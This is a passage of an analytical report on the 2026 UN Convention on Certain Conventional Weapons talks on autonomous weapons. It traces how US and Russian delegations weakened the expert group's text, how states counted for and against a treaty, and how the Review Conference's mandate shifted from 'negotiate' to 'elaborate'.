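On Friday afternoon he suggested that the group "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and meet again at half past seven. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

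The most detailed account of what happened in private comes from The Washington Post, relayed in 谭's Xinhua dispatch. Citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, the newspaper reported that US and Russian officials extensively rewrote the text on the last day in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

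The two published lists of deletions overlap:

- The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch both report the loss of the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, and of the reference to ethical considerations.
- Human Rights Watch adds traceability, explainability and the references to design and development. It also says the text now covers only IHL, where it had covered all international law.
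- The Washington Post adds a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike.

The Chair removed explainability on 3 September, not on the last day. He also told the preparatory meeting that the requirement of judgement and control serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase is narrower than "international law" but can be read as wider than IHL, because much of human rights law continues to apply in war.

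The newspaper reported a requirement to review targets before a strike. If it had applied to every target, it would have ruled out autonomous weapons altogether. The December draft contained no such rule, but it did ask for a human assessment of legal obligations. The newspaper may have been describing that assessment, or a later version of it, in simpler terms.

Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It campaigns for a treaty, but its account matches the newspaper's, and Austria complained within days that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes. China and Israel had also opposed some of these words in open session. Removing "reliable" went further than the US delegation's public proposal, which had kept reliability.

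That removal is also hard to reconcile with the president's June memorandum, which calls for reliable AI. The US delegation evidently did not object to reliable weapons. It may have thought the sentence misstated the law, or it may have wanted to avoid an international standard by which others could judge American weapons.

### How many states wanted a treaty

According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair planned in March to leave recommendations out of the report so that the Review Conference could decide the next step. The final report nevertheless recommends that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide "by consensus" how the group's work should continue. Supporters of a treaty had a majority by then, but a majority would not be enough for a decision by consensus.

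The published counts of that majority vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch reported 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). Stop Killer Robots' mid-conference headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The campaign's figure of 130 includes governments that favour a treaty in principle.

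According to the Lieber Institute's article, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control in March. But Varella, who reported on the session, describes them as supporting negotiations based on the rolling text, which a state can do without having settled on a standard.

On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. France, Germany and Italy were among them, but the United Kingdom was not. The group proposed three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, to produce a draft protocol, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought a similar one-year plan to the conference.

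### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The ICRC appealed to states again midweek. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the group's drafts had avoided.

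A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal's wording in the closed meetings that followed.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Both the verb and the legal form were in doubt |
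| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption | The promise of a treaty disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force was left open |
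| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | The content was left open too |

Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. But his description of the result matches the other reports. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch, also says that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. JURIST, citing the draft final document that delegates approved, describes a mandate for the GGE to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028.

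It is easier to say who blocked some words than others. Løvold reports that Russia refused "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The refusal is consistent with Russia's public position in September that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". The United States had opposed a binding mandate throughout, but it is less clear that it would have blocked the two o'clock text, which no longer promised a treaty.

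Advocates called the outcome an empty agreement and a "nothing burger". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The mandates of the GGE on LAWS support a more moderate view than either, because each has been slightly more definite than the one before. In 2021, according to its 2022 report, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". From 2023 it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". It must now elaborate the instrument itself.

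The verb may also matter less than one would expect from the argument over it. In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later, so a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to binding law. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, whereas the conference in Geneva named only "an instrument". Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore lost more by giving up the word "protocol" than by giving up "negotiate".

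### Legal force

The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert group will make a recommendation on this. According to JURIST, states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework once the drafting is complete.

IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, so NPR went too far in concluding that they would remain "unregulated" for at least two years. The outcome does postpone agreement on how much judgement and control the law requires of the people who use them.

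A government that dislikes the term "human control" may accept it in voluntary guidelines but resist it in a protocol. Because the legal form will be decided last, the government does not know which it is drafting, so it has reason to treat every sentence as if it might become binding. This happened in September, when delegations fought over "shall", "must" and "should" in a non-binding report.

The consensus rule also favours governments that want no new law, because they can block a protocol first in the expert group and then among the parties. Supporters of a treaty can block a weak text too, but that would leave them with existing law, which Russia and the United States say is enough.

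Austria and its partners could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they will now have to. They could write a strict definition of human control and adopt it by vote, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom also wants to keep it in the CCW.
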